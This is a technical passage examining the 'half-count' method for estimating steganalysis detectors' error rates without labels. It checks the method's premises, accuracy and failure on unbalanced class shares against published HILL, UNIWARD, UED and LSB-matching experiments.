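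The result changes more with the Type 1 filter alone. Two coin flips contradict each other half the time, so $d = 1/2$ and the factor is 1. In the same test set, the filter would flag about 400 images and there would be about 400 errors, so the count would not need halving. The total would be right even though flagged hard samples were no more likely to be wrong than unflagged ones. About 200 of the 400 flagged images would be errors, as would about 200 of the 400 unflagged hard samples.

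The factor of one half therefore depends on filters that catch nearly every hard sample, and the Type 2 filter makes them that strict. Labels that are not random can also make $g$ exactly $1/2$ and $d$ exactly 1. If each classifier gives all hard samples the same label, the filters flag every one of them. If half of the hard samples are covers, half of the primary classifier's labels on them are correct. This lopsided labelling gives the right answer only because the classes are balanced.

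One of the 2019 experiments fits this case better than it fits coin flips. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías trained a detector for HILL on BOSS and tested it on ALASKA, where its error rate was 48.1%. The filters flagged 950 of the 1,000 test images. Independent coin flips would have produced only about 875 flagged images, give or take about 10, even if all the images had been hard.

### The premises against the published counts

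The published tables allow a direct test of the premises. For each experiment, they list the numbers of right and wrong labels from the primary classifier, both for all the test images and for the unflagged images only. Subtracting the unflagged counts from the totals gives the results for the flagged images. Neither the 2019 paper nor the 2022 paper reports these differences, so the figures for flagged images below are calculated from their tables.

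The basic experiment used HILL at 0.4 bits per pixel, with both training and test images from BOSS. The test set had 500 covers and 500 stego images.

| | Primary classifier right | Primary classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 319 | 163 | 482 |
| Unflagged | 437 | 81 | 518 |
| All | 756 | 244 | 1,000 |

The primary classifier was wrong on only 34% of the flagged images, or 163 of them. If it had been guessing, it would have been wrong on about 241, with a chance variation of about 11. Its error rate was below one half for both labels, at about 31% for the flagged images it labelled "cover" and 35% for those it labelled "stego".

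The classifier gets 16% of the unflagged images wrong, and these 81 errors are a third of the 244 total. A flagged image is about twice as likely to be misclassified as an unflagged one, so the flags are somewhat informative. But the filters have not separated the images on which the classifier is guessing from those it is certain to get right.

Megías and Lerch-Hostalot sometimes treat all flagged images as ones on which the classifier guessed. In one 2022 experiment, they used a detector trained on HILL to look for UNIWARD. The filters flagged 500 of 1,000 images, and they concluded that the detector was guessing on about half of the test set. Yet it had labelled 342 of those 500 images (68%) correctly.

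Even so, the half-count estimate in the basic experiment is 24.1%, close to the true error rate of 24.4%. The argument overestimates the number of errors among the flagged images and underestimates it among the others, and here the two mistakes almost cancel.

### When the mistakes cancel

Let $R$ be the number of flagged images that the primary classifier labels correctly, $W$ the number of flagged images that it gets wrong, and $U$ the number of unflagged errors. The true number of errors is $W + U$. The half-count estimate puts it at $(R + W)/2$. The difference between the estimate and the truth is

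$$\frac{R+W}{2} - (W+U) = \frac{R-W}{2} - U.$$

The estimate is exact when $U = (R-W)/2$, that is, when the number of unflagged errors is half the amount by which right labels outnumber wrong ones among the flagged images. In the basic experiment, $(R-W)/2 = (319 - 163)/2 = 78$ and $U = 81$, so the estimate is too low by 3 errors in 1,000 images.

The same arithmetic works for any of the published experiments. Those below all have balanced classes, and their tests have 1,000 images unless the table gives another number.

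| Experiment | Errors | Flagged | Flagged and wrong | $(R-W)/2$ | Unflagged errors | Half the flagged count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HILL, BOSS to BOSS | 244 | 482 | 163 | 78 | 81 | 241 |
| HILL, BOSS to BOSS, 10,000 images | 2,515 | 5,037 | 1,782 | 736.5 | 733 | 2,518.5 |
| HILL, BOSS to ALASKA | 481 | 950 | 468 | 7 | 13 | 475 |
| UED, BOSS to BOSS, JPEG quality 75 | 29 | 63 | 4 | 27.5 | 25 | 31.5 |
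| LSB matching, BOSS to BOWS2 | 127 | 195 | 56 | 41.5 | 71 | 97.5 |
| HILL and UNIWARD mixed, EfficientNet | 100 | 294 | 66 | 81 | 34 | 147 |

The near-cancellation in the basic experiment also occurs in the run with 10,000 images, so it was not an accident of a small sample. Only 35% of the flagged images were misclassified, and the filters missed 733 errors, but the estimated number of errors was off by less than 4. Part of this closeness comes from a further cancellation between the two labels. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías note that the number of flagged images labelled "cover" should be about twice the number of false negatives, and the number labelled "stego" about twice the number of false positives. In the large run, halving these counts gives estimates of 1,192 false negatives, which is 45 below the actual 1,237, and 1,326.5 false positives, which is 48.5 above the actual 1,278.

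Of all these experiments, the one on ALASKA comes closest to satisfying the premises. The detector misclassifies about 49% of the flagged images, and only 13 errors are unflagged. This is because the detector has failed almost completely. It is wrong about nearly half of all images, and the filters flag nearly all images, so about half of the flagged images are necessarily misclassified.

The premises are far from true in the UED experiment. The filters flagged 63 images, 59 of which the primary classifier had labeled correctly, and missed 25 of its 29 errors. The half-count estimate was still 3.15%, close to the true 2.9%, even though the flags were a poor guide to which predictions were wrong.

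Cancellation fails for LSB matching at 0.1 bits per pixel with a detector trained on BOSS and tested on BOWS2. The filters missed 71 of the 127 errors, and the correctly labeled images among those flagged offset only 41.5 of the missed errors, so the estimate was 9.75% when the true error rate was 12.7%. Most of the shortfall comes from covers misclassified as stego images. There were 105 of these, but half the number of flagged "stego" predictions is only 76.5.

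In the EfficientNet experiment from the previous section, the estimate was instead too high. The filters flagged 228 correctly labelled images and missed only 34 errors, so the estimated error rate was 14.7% when the true rate was 10%.

Neither paper mentions that the mistakes cancel or explains why they should. The estimate works only because the share of correctly labelled images that the filters flag rises and falls with the error rate. This share ranges from 6% in the UED experiment to 93% on ALASKA. In the basic experiment, the filters flagged 42% of the correctly labelled images and 67% of the errors. If they flagged 42% of correctly labelled images in every test set, a perfect classifier would have an estimated error rate of 21%.

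### Why the count can follow the errors

A simple model may explain this. It uses the invented feature from the previous section, with class averages of 10, 14 and 18, boundaries at 12 and 16, and a shift of exactly 4 per message. The values now follow a bell curve around each class average, with a standard deviation of 3.

About 25% of the covers have values above 12, and the primary classifier misclassifies them. By symmetry, another 25% have values below 8. The primary classifier labels these correctly, but their values stay below 12 after re-embedding, so it labels the re-embedded versions "cover" too, and the Type 2 filter flags them. The pattern is reversed for stego images. The primary classifier misclassifies those below 12, and the filter flags those above 16 because the secondary classifier labels them "double-stego".

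In a balanced set of 1,000 images, this model gives about 252 errors and 275 flagged images. Only about 23 images, the covers above 16 and the stego images below 8, are in both groups. But both counts depend on how widely the images scatter compared with the shift that one message causes, so both rise if the scatter is wider or the message is shorter. The number of flags can therefore follow the number of errors even when the filters are poor at finding which images are misclassified, as in the UED experiment.

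In the model, the correct factor is about 0.9 rather than one half, because 28% of the test set is flagged and the error rate is 25%. The model produces too few flags because all its messages move an image by the same amount, and the Type 1 filter flags nothing in that case. Real messages move images unevenly, which adds flags and lowers the correct factor. How far it falls depends on how often the two classifiers misclassify the same image.

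### What half the disagreement measures

For the Type 1 filter, this dependence has an exact form. Let $e_1$ be the primary classifier's error rate on the originals and $e_2$ the secondary classifier's error rate on the re-embedded versions. Let $J$ be the share of images on which both are wrong. The primary classifier alone is wrong on a share $e_1 - J$ of the images, and the secondary classifier alone on a share $e_2 - J$. The filter flags an image when exactly one of them is wrong, so the share it flags is $D = e_1 + e_2 - 2J$. Dividing by two gives

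$$\frac{D}{2} = \frac{e_1+e_2}{2} - J.$$

With two classes, half the disagreement rate equals the average of the two classifiers' error rates minus the rate at which both are wrong. This holds without any assumption about hard samples, guessing or class shares. With three or more classes it can fail, because both classifiers can be wrong and still disagree.

Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, proves the same identity for pairs of two-class classifiers drawn from a weighted collection. He uses it to show that a majority vote's error rate is at most four times the classifiers' average error rate minus twice their average disagreement. If the classifiers have an average error rate of 20% and disagree on 30% of inputs on average, the vote is wrong at most 20% of the time. Unlabelled data are enough to measure the disagreement, but estimating the average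 error rate still requires labelled data, because the identity relates one measurable quantity to three unknown ones. This limitation also applies to methods that compare separately trained models.

Since $J$ cannot be negative, the identity guarantees that half the Type 1 disagreement is never more than the average of the two error rates. But this average can be far from the primary classifier's own error rate. In the LSB replacement example, the average was 25%, and the secondary classifier made all the errors.

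The Type 2 filter does not fit the identity, because it checks single outputs against an answer that the analyst knows in advance. Let $T$ be the share of images that only the Type 2 filter flags. Both filters together then flag a share

$$\frac{F}{N} = e_1 + e_2 - 2J + T,$$

and the half-count estimate equals $e_1$ exactly when

$$T + (e_2 - e_1) = 2J.$$

This restates the cancellation condition in terms of the two classifiers. Errors shared by both classifiers lower the estimate. Extra errors by the secondary classifier raise it, and so do flags from the Type 2 filter alone.

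The published tables do not give separate flag counts for the two filters, but they do limit what those counts could be. Both classifiers are wrong on every unflagged error, so $J$ is at least 8.1% in the basic HILL experiment. If the error rate of 27.7% given earlier for a secondary classifier on BOSS also holds for this test set, the Type 1 filter flagged at most $24.4 + 27.7 - 2 \times 8.1 = 35.9\%$ of the images. In that case, at least 123 of the 482 flagged images were flagged only by the Type 2 filter. Without those images, halving the flagged share would give an estimate of 18% or less, well below the true 24.4%.

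In the EfficientNet experiment, the primary network had an error rate of 10% and the secondary network 19.3%. The two filters together flagged 29.4% of the images, almost exactly the sum of those rates. Both networks were wrong on at least 3.4% of the images, so the Type 1 filter flagged at most 22.5%, and the Type 2 filter must have flagged at least 6.9% that the Type 1 filter did not. Halving the total gave 14.7%, which is close to the networks' average error rate but nearly 5 points above the primary network's.

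## How close the estimate comes on balanced test sets

In 2019, Lerch-Hostalot and Megías compared the half-count estimate with the true error rate in 57 tests on balanced sets. The estimate was within 2 percentage points of the truth in 40 of them. It missed by 1.3 points on average and by 5 points at worst. (The paper lists each result separately. These totals, and the other comparisons across tests below, are calculated from its tables.)

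Each test set had 500 covers and 500 stego images, except in three larger tests, which repeated the main HILL experiment on 10,000 images to check that 1,000 were enough for stable results. The training and test sets used the same embedding algorithm and rate, since a wrongly guessed rate makes the estimate less accurate. The training set usually had 9,500 images. For the larger tests, the paper gives the training size as 5,000 images in one place and 10,000 in another, probably because the larger figure counts a cover and a stego version of each photograph.

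The first table covers the algorithms that embed in pixels. Each cell gives the true error rate followed by the estimate, both in percent. The detectors are ensemble classifiers with Rich Models, except in the three SRNet rows.

| Algorithm, bits per pixel, training images | Tested on BOSS | Tested on BOWS2 | Tested on ALASKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HILL, 0.4, BOSS | 24.4 / 24.1 | 45.3 / 43.65 | 48.1 / 47.5 |
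| The same, 10,000 test images | 25.15 / 25.19 | 43.28 / 44.26 | 48.26 / 47.64 |
| HILL, 0.4, BOWS2 | 31.4 / 30.55 | 20.6 / 19.0 | 47.1 / 46.85 |
| HILL, 0.4, ALASKA | 41.1 / 39.05 | 37.1 / 37.3 | 29.5 / 28.95 |
| HILL, 0.2, BOSS | 35.3 / 35.45 | 48.5 / 48.75 | – |
| UNIWARD, 0.4, BOSS | 20.3 / 19.65 | 43.3 / 38.3 | 48.3 / 48.05 |
| UNIWARD, 0.2, BOSS | 33.6 / 32.05 | 46.5 / 46.2 | – |
| LSB matching, 0.1, BOSS | 8.6 / 7.8 | 12.7 / 9.75 | 47.3 / 45.0 |
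| HILL, 0.4, BOSS, SRNet | 25.2 / 26.35 | 26.0 / 28.55 | 38.4 / 38.25 |
| HILL, 0.4, BOWS2, SRNet | 35.7 / 32.5 | 26.7 / 27.2 | 38.8 / 38.05 |
| HILL, 0.4, ALASKA, SRNet | 39.0 / 41.2 | 39.3 / 39.3 | 39.4 / 39.1 |

The estimate was about as accurate at the lower embedding rates as at the higher ones. With SRNet, it ranged from 3.2 points too low to 2.55 points too high. The SRNet results can't be compared fairly with those for Rich Models, because Lerch-Hostalot and Megías shrank the images to 256 × 256 pixels for SRNet.

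For the JPEG tests, they compressed all three collections once at quality 75 and once at quality 95, which discards less detail. The detectors were ensemble classifiers with Gabor features, and the embedding rate was always 0.4.

| Algorithm, JPEG quality, training images | Tested on BOSS | Tested on BOWS2 | Tested on ALASKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| UED, 75, BOSS | 2.9 / 3.15 | 3.0 / 3.55 | 20.9 / 23.15 |
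| UED, 75, BOWS2 | 3.5 / 3.05 | 2.4 / 3.4 | 20.7 / 24.35 |
| UED, 75, ALASKA | 6.8 / 8.05 | 8.9 / 9.25 | 8.0 / 9.55 |
| J-UNIWARD, 75, BOSS | 8.2 / 9.1 | 10.0 / 9.9 | – |
| J-UNIWARD, 75, BOWS2 | 9.6 / 11.65 | 9.7 / 9.9 | – |
| UED, 95, BOSS | 15.3 / 13.1 | 19.0 / 16.35 | 43.1 / 41.45 |
| UED, 95, BOWS2 | 16.9 / 14.6 | 16.6 / 15.25 | 41.8 / 39.95 |
| UED, 95, ALASKA | 23.5 / 20.65 | 24.0 / 21.0 | 30.4 / 26.65 |
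| J-UNIWARD, 95, BOSS | 22.8 / 22.95 | 26.4 / 25.6 | – |
| J-UNIWARD, 95, BOWS2 | 24.6 / 23.8 | 26.0 / 23.8 | – |

### Following the error to a new image source

The main practical claim for the method is that the estimate rises when a change of image source makes a detector worse, and the tables support this. When the HILL detector trained on BOSS was tested on BOWS2 instead of BOSS, its error rate rose by 20.9 points and the estimate rose by 19.55. On ALASKA, the rises were 23.7 and 23.4 points.

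In the 36 tests where the training and test collections differed, the half-count estimate was off by 1.5 points on average. An analyst who instead assumed that the error rate measured on the training collection still held would have been off by an average of 11.5 points.

The estimate also stayed low when a change of source did little harm. With UED at quality 75, a detector trained on BOSS did almost as well on BOWS2 as on BOSS, and the estimate stayed below 4%. On ALASKA the same detector's error rate was 20.9%, and the estimate rose to 23.15%. An alarm that responded to any change in the images might have gone off for both BOWS2 and ALASKA. With UED at quality 95, a detector trained on ALASKA had a lower error rate on BOSS and BOWS2 than on ALASKA itself, and the estimate fell too.

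Small changes in the error rate are harder to detect. For LSB matching, moving from BOSS to BOWS2 raised the error rate by 4.1 points but the estimate by less than 2. With SRNet, the same move raised the error rate by 0.8 points and the estimate by 2.2.

Some of the agreement is also easy to achieve. The true error rate was above 40% in 13 of the 57 tests, and when a detector fails almost completely on a balanced set, the estimate and the true rate are both close to 50%. The tests with moderate error rates are therefore more informative.

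An analyst cannot tell from a high estimate what caused the errors. Abecidan and colleagues divide a detector's error rate on a new source into two parts. The "intrinsic difficulty" is the error rate of a detector trained on that same source, and the "regret" is the excess due to training elsewhere. For HILL on ALASKA, the detector trained on ALASKA had an error rate of 29.5% and the one trained on BOSS had an error rate of 48.1%, so the regret was 18.6 points. The half-count estimates only the total, so an analyst who had only its estimate of 47.5% could not tell whether better-matched training images would help.

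### Which misses exceed chance

Even an estimate that is right on average will miss on a sample of 1,000 images. In the basic HILL experiment the filters flagged 482 of the 1,000. The standard error, which measures how much a figure typically varies from one sample to another, is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{0.482 \times 0.518}{1000}} \approx 0.008$$

for the half-count, or 0.8 points.

But the measured error rate varies between samples too, and it comes from the same images as the half-count. The relevant figure is the standard error of the difference between them. To find it, give each image a score equal to its contribution to the half-count minus its contribution to the error count. A flagged image scores $+\tfrac12$ if its label is right and $-\tfrac12$ if it is wrong. An unflagged error scores $-1$, and any other image scores 0. The average score, $m$, is the estimate minus the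 true error rate. With $F$ flagged images and $U$ unflagged errors among $N$ images, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{F/4+U}{N}-m^2\right)}.$$

In the basic experiment, $F = 482$ and $U = 81$, which gives 1.4 points. The estimate was off by 0.3 points, well within that.

Five of the 57 misses are larger than two standard errors:

| Test | Estimate minus truth, in points | Standard error, in points | Ratio |
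|---|---|---|---|
| LSB matching, BOSS to BOWS2 | −2.95 | 1.1 | −2.7 |
| UNIWARD at 0.4, BOSS to BOWS2 | −5.0 | 1.9 | −2.7 |
| UED at quality 75, BOWS2 to ALASKA | +3.65 | 1.5 | +2.5 |
| UED at quality 95, ALASKA to ALASKA | −3.75 | 1.5 | −2.4 |
| HILL with SRNet, BOWS2 to BOSS | −3.2 | 1.5 | −2.1 |

Among 57 tests, chance alone would produce two or three misses of this size, so none of the five is strong evidence of bias by itself. The standard errors are also approximate because the images in a test set are not fully independent. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías made the stego images from the same photographs as the covers.

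The pattern is clearer for UED. At quality 95 the estimate was too low in all nine tests, by 2.4 points on average. At quality 75 it was too high in eight of nine, by an average of 1.2 points over all nine. The nine tests at each quality share detectors and test images, so they are not independent. But the three quality-95 tests with matched sources each use a different detector and a different set of photographs, and there the estimate was also too low by an average of 2.4 points, about three times the standard error of 0.8. This pattern was picked out after the results were known, but it suggests a real bias. The opposing mistakes described in the previous section cancel only roughly, and which is larger seems to depend on the compression.

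This bias can mislead an analyst who compares estimates. The detector for UED trained on BOWS2 had an error rate of 20.7% on ALASKA at quality 75. The one trained on BOSS had an error rate of 19.0% on BOWS2 at quality 95. The estimates were 24.35% and 16.35%, so a difference of 1.7 points looked like 8 points.

The larger HILL tests give the best evidence that any bias can be small. With 10,000 images, the standard error of the miss is about half a point, and the estimates missed by less than 0.1 points on BOSS, 1.0 on BOWS2 and 0.6 on ALASKA. With 100 images, the standard error is about 4.5 points if individual images vary as much as in the basic experiment.

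### Simpler estimates as a comparison

The 2019 tables contain no other label-free estimate. An obvious alternative is the detector's average confidence, which needs no secondary classifier or re-embedding and could have been calculated from SRNet's output scores or the share of votes in the ensemble classifier. Average confidence tends to be too optimistic when the data change, so the half-count might well have been more accurate here, but the experiments do not show by how much. Megías and Lerch-Hostalot reviewed 12 earlier works on steganalysis in 2022 and credited none of them with predicting a detector's error, which may explain why they had no established method in their field to compare against.

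One even simpler check is possible with the published counts. Suppose an analyst knows that a set is balanced, as the half-count also assumes. Let $S$ be the number of images that the detector labels "stego". If it made no mistakes, $S$ would be $N/2$. Each false positive raises $S$ by one and each false negative lowers it by one, so

$$S - \frac{N}{2} = FP - FN.$$

The total number of errors, $FP + FN$, is at least the size of this difference, so the error rate is at least $|S/N - \tfrac12|$.

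In the UNIWARD test on BOWS2, the detector labelled 903 of the 1,000 images "stego". Only 500 were stego, so at least 403 of its labels must have been wrong, a minimum error rate of 40.3%. The half-count estimate of 38.3% is below that minimum and therefore impossible. Replacing it with the minimum would have reduced the largest miss in the tables from 5 percentage points to 3. The HILL detector labelled 939 BOWS2 images "stego", so its error rate was at least 43.9%, just above the half-count estimate of 43.65%.

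This minimum cannot replace the half-count, because false positives and false negatives offset each other in it. In the basic HILL experiment, the minimum was only 4%, while the true error rate was 24.4%. On ALASKA, the same detector had a minimum of 21.9% and an error rate of 48.1%. But the minimum is easy to calculate, and it shows that part of the half-count's success on BOWS2 could have come from the label counts alone.

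The label counts also help separate the two kinds of error. When the detector for UED at quality 95 moved from BOSS to ALASKA, it labelled only 211 of 1,000 images "stego", so it must have made 289 more false negatives than false positives. The half-count estimated 414.5 errors in total, which implies about 352 false negatives and 63 false positives. The true numbers were 360 and 71.

### EfficientNet and tests by other researchers

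In a 2022 experiment, Megías and Lerch-Hostalot used EfficientNet B0, the smallest of a family of networks originally designed for ordinary image recognition. The photographs came from a second ALASKA contest. Besides the 1,000 test images, they set aside another 1,000 for validation, which they used to decide when to stop training. To re-embed each image, they picked one of the ten combinations of algorithm and rate at random.

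The estimate of 14.7% is almost 50% higher than the true 10.0%, though the 2022 paper calls it "quite a good approximation". The difference is about 4.6 times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. As the previous section showed, the secondary network's extra mistakes account for much of the excess. The primary network's error rate on the validation images was 8.2%, which was closer to the truth than the half-count, as expected, since the validation and test images came from the same collection. Testing whether the half-count adds anything for EfficientNet would require images from a new source, and the paper does not report such a test.

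The same paper's experiment with erased Rich Models features gives four additional comparisons on balanced test sets. The estimate was 3.3 points too high with only non-directional features, and between 0.35 and 1.75 points too low in the other three cases. These differences are similar in size to those of 2019.

In 2023, Lerch-Hostalot and Megías used pairs of EfficientNet networks for eight embedding algorithms, four for pixels and four for JPEG files. For each person's collection of 10 to 50 images, they calculated an estimated accuracy (one minus the half-count) and used it to help judge that person. They report how often the final judgements were right, but do not compare the estimated accuracies with the true ones. The estimates must be noisy with so few images. If the variation in the basic HILL experiment is typical, the difference between estimated and true accuracy would have a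 standard error of about 6 points for 50 images and 14 points for 10.

All of this evidence comes from the same two researchers. The 57 tests of 2019 also reuse three image collections, all prepared for steganography or watermarking contests. As of 2026, no other group is known to have replicated the results, although researchers are still working on source mismatch. Abecidan and colleagues published a new remedy that year and note that real sets may be small and unlabelled, with a highly skewed balance between covers and stego images. All the sets tested in this section were exactly half covers and half stego images.

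## Why unbalanced classes break the estimate

On a test set that contains only covers or only stego images, the half-count estimate can be wrong by 50 percentage points. The HILL detector that Lerch-Hostalot and Megías trained on BOSS and tested on BOWS2 misclassified 89.2% of the 500 covers, but the estimate was 39.5%. It misclassified only 1.4% of the 500 stego images, but the estimate was 47.8%. When the same detector was tested on all 1,000 images together, so that the classes were balanced, the estimate was off by less than 2 points.

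The class shares varied across 12 experiments, all with detectors trained on BOSS. The embedding rate was 0.4 bits per pixel for HILL and UNIWARD and 0.1 for LSB matching. Each cell below gives the true error rate followed by the half-count estimate, both in percent.

| Algorithm, test images | All covers | Two thirds covers | One third covers | All stego |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HILL, BOSS | 28.4 / 23.6 | 25.7 / 24.1 | 23.2 / 24.2 | 20.4 / 24.6 |
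| HILL, BOWS2 | 89.2 / 39.5 | 60.3 / 42.3 | 30.7 / 44.7 | 1.4 / 47.8 |
| HILL, ALASKA | 70.0 / 47.1 | 54.5 / 47.3 | 40.3 / 47.9 | 26.2 / 47.9 |
| HILL, BOSS, larger run | 25.6 / 24.8 | 25.1 / 25.0 | 24.8 / 25.4 | 24.7 / 25.6 |
| HILL, BOWS2, larger run | 82.8 / 41.0 | 56.4 / 43.2 | 29.8 / 45.4 | 3.7 / 47.6 |
| HILL, ALASKA, larger run | 69.3 / 47.3 | 55.2 / 47.5 | 41.2 / 47.8 | 27.2 / 47.9 |
| UNIWARD, BOSS | 24.4 / 18.3 | 22.4 / 19.5 | 19.2 / 19.9 | 16.2 / 21.0 |
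| UNIWARD, BOWS2 | 83.6 / 31.1 | 56.7 / 35.7 | 29.7 / 40.8 | 3.0 / 45.5 |
| UNIWARD, ALASKA | 76.0 / 47.3 | 56.8 / 47.8 | 38.5 / 48.7 | 20.6 / 48.8 |
| LSB matching, BOSS | 8.8 / 7.8 | 9.2 / 7.7 | 8.7 / 7.6 | 8.4 / 7.8 |
| LSB matching, BOWS2 | 21.0 / 8.4 | 15.2 / 7.8 | 12.3 / 10.9 | 4.4 / 11.1 |
| LSB matching, ALASKA | 74.4 / 43.1 | 56.7 / 44.4 | 38.7 / 45.8 | 20.2 / 46.9 |

(The running text of the 2019 paper gives slightly different estimates for two of these tests. The figures here come from its tables.)

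The four tests in each row are not independent because they reuse the same covers and stego images, each leaving out half or all of one class. The one-class sets have 500 images and the mixed sets have 750, or ten times as many in the larger runs.

Over these 48 tests, the estimate was off by 14.6 points on average, compared with 1.3 points on balanced sets. (This average and the comparisons across tests below are calculated from the published tables.) The average error was 7.5 points when one class was twice as large as the other, and 21.7 points when the set had only one class. In 14 of the tests, the true error rate was above 50%, the highest value a half-count can give.

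### Lopsided guessing

The derivation of the half-count assumes that a classifier gets half of its guesses right. Whether it does depends on the class shares and on how often it guesses each class. Suppose the primary classifier labels a share $q$ of the hard samples "stego", whatever their true class, and that a share $p$ of the hard samples are covers. It gets a share $q$ of those covers wrong. The other hard samples are stego images, and it gets a share $1-q$ of them wrong. Its error rate on hard samples is therefore

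$$g = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \frac12 + \frac{(2p-1)(2q-1)}{2}.$$

The second term is zero if $p = 1/2$, so on a balanced set the classifier gets half of its guesses wrong even if it always guesses "stego". The term is also zero if $q = 1/2$, when the classifier guesses each class with equal probability, so unbalanced classes distort the estimate only if the guesses are unbalanced too.

On BOWS2, the primary classifier labelled 829 of the 873 flagged images (95%) "stego". With $q = 0.95$, the formula gives a 95% error rate on hard samples if they are all covers and 5% if they are all stego images. The half-count uses 50% in both cases.

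In the larger run on BOSS, 53% of the flagged images had the label "stego", so the formula gives an error rate on hard samples between 47% and 53%, whatever the proportion of each class. As expected, the estimate stayed accurate. With 5,000 covers and no stego images, the estimate was 24.76% and the true error rate was 25.56%.

That detector was not really guessing, though. It labelled 38% of the flagged covers "stego" and 67% of the flagged stego images, so its labels still carried some information about the true class. A description that does not depend on guessing uses only the error rates and the flagged shares. With $a$ and $b$ again standing for the detector's error rates on covers and on stego images, and $f_c$ and $f_s$ for the shares of covers and stego images that the filters flag,

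$$\text{Err} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b, \qquad \text{half-count} = p\,\frac{f_c}{2} + (1-p)\,\frac{f_s}{2}.$$

The true error rate and the estimate both change linearly as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, so if they agree at both ends, they agree everywhere between. On BOSS they nearly agree, because the detector's two error rates are similar and so are the two flagged shares. On BOWS2 the true error rate rises from 1.4% to 89.2% while the estimate falls from 47.8% to 39.5%. The lines cross at $p = 0.48$, and the estimate is accurate only near that point.

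Unbalanced classes were also harmless in a 2022 test with LSB matching at 0.2 bits per pixel. Megías and Lerch-Hostalot tried four proportions of covers, from two thirds to none. The true error rate stayed between 4.4% and 5.6%, and the half-count was always within 0.8 percentage points of it.

### Why the estimate moves the wrong way

When the class shares change, the estimate can move in the opposite direction from the true error rate. In all 12 experiments, the true error rate was higher on the all-cover set than on the all-stego set, but the estimate was lower on the all-cover set in 11 experiments and the same on both sets in the other.

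The invented feature from earlier sections suggests why. Its values are near 10 for covers, 14 for stego images and 18 for double-stego images, and the boundaries are at 12 and 16. Suppose a new camera adds 4 to every value. Its covers are now near 14, where stego images normally fall. The primary classifier labels them "stego", and after re-embedding raises them to about 18, the secondary classifier labels them "double-stego". All four outputs fit a stego image, so every cover is misclassified without being flagged.

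The stego images from this camera are at 18. The primary classifier correctly labels them "stego", but the secondary classifier labels the originals "double-stego", which breaks the Type 2 filter. The filters therefore flag every correct label and none of the wrong ones. The estimate would be 0% on an all-cover set, where the true error rate would be 100%, and 50% on an all-stego set, where the true rate would be 0%.

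The real results on BOWS2 show the same pattern but are less extreme. The filters flagged 79% of the covers and 96% of the stego images, and 89 of the 90 unflagged errors were covers. The detector labelled nearly everything in BOWS2 "stego", so the shift in the example is probably a fair but simplified account of what happened.

### Reading the estimate as performance on a balanced set

Lerch-Hostalot and Megías noticed that on unbalanced sets the estimate stays close to the error rate the detector would have on a balanced set. On this reading, the 47.8% estimate for the all-stego BOWS2 set is correct as an estimate of the error rate on a balanced BOWS2 set. The detector does not work on BOWS2, even though its error rate on the all-stego set is only 1.4%.

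Their tables support this reading. In the 48 unbalanced tests, the half-count differed from the detector's true error rate on the corresponding balanced set by an average of 1.8 percentage points. The largest difference was 12.2 points, for UNIWARD on the BOWS2 covers, where the half-count was 31.1% and the balanced error rate was 43.3%.

A set of covers can provide information about errors on stego images, partly because re-embedding turns the covers into stego images. The Type 2 filter then checks whether the primary classifier recognises them, which tests the classifier on stego images from the same source. The analyst cannot turn stego images back into covers. For all-stego sets, the agreement depends on the filters flagging similar shares of both classes.

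The balanced error rate, the average of $a$ and $b$, is the right measure for deciding whether a detector works at all on a new source, or for comparing detectors whose test sets have different class shares. Megías and Lerch-Hostalot give the example of a "dummy" classifier that always outputs "cover". It makes no mistakes on a set of covers, but an analyst who relied on that figure could badly underestimate its error on the next batch of images.

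The half-count is the wrong number for someone who wants to know how many predictions in the current batch are wrong. Hidden messages may well be rare in practice. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images from a source like BOWS2 contain one. With the error rates above, the detector would misclassify about 8,830 images, or 88%, but the half-count would be about 40%.

Even an accurate overall error rate can leave out what matters most to such a user, which is how many of the flagged images are covers. If the same 10,000 images came from a source like BOSS, the detector would correctly flag about 80 of the 100 stego images and wrongly flag about 2,810 covers. The overall error rate would be 28%, but 97% of the flagged images would be covers. Anyone who has to act on individual flagged images needs the false-positive rate and the class shares separately, and the half-count provides neither.

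### Correcting for a known class share

In 2019, the two researchers left an estimate for unbalanced sets to future work, and in 2022 Megías and Lerch-Hostalot supplied one. Let $F_C$ be the number of flagged images that the primary classifier labels "cover", and $F_S$ the number it labels "stego". If these labels are guesses unrelated to the true classes, a share $p$ of the $F_S$ images are really covers, and a share $1-p$ of the $F_C$ images are really stego. Assuming again that there are no unflagged errors, the estimated error rate is

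$$\widehat{\text{Err}}_p = \frac{p\,F_S + (1-p)\,F_C}{N}.$$

With $p = 1/2$ this is the half-count. Unlike the half-count, it can exceed 50%.

The correction greatly improves the estimates on BOWS2. For the all-cover set, $p = 1$ and $F_S = 357$, so the corrected estimate is $357/500 = 71.4\%$. This is still well below the true 89.2%, but much closer than the uncorrected 39.5%. For the all-stego set, the corrected estimate is 1.2% and the true rate is 1.4%.

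On the 500 BOSS covers, however, the correction makes the estimate worse. With $F_S = 101$, the corrected estimate is 20.2%, compared with 23.6% for the uncorrected half-count and a true error rate of 28.4%.

When a set contains only covers, every flagged image labelled "stego" is an error and every flagged image labelled "cover" is correct. The formula therefore counts the 101 flagged errors exactly, but it leaves out the 41 unflagged ones. On a balanced set, it would overcount errors among the flagged images, which would roughly make up for the unflagged errors. A one-class set has no overcount, so the result is a lower bound on the error rate.

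The 2019 tables show where the correction helps, if the analyst knows the true class share:

| Unbalanced sets | Number of tests | Average miss of the half-count, in points | Average miss of the corrected estimate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two to one, tested on BOSS | 8 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Two to one, tested on BOWS2 or ALASKA | 16 | 10.6 | 2.7 |
| One class, tested on BOSS | 8 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| One class, tested on BOWS2 or ALASKA | 16 | 31.1 | 6.2 |

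On one-class sets, the correction made the estimate worse in all eight tests on BOSS, the source of the training images, and better in all 16 tests on other sources. An analyst who doesn't know whether the test images come from the training source therefore can't tell whether the correction will help, although the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss.

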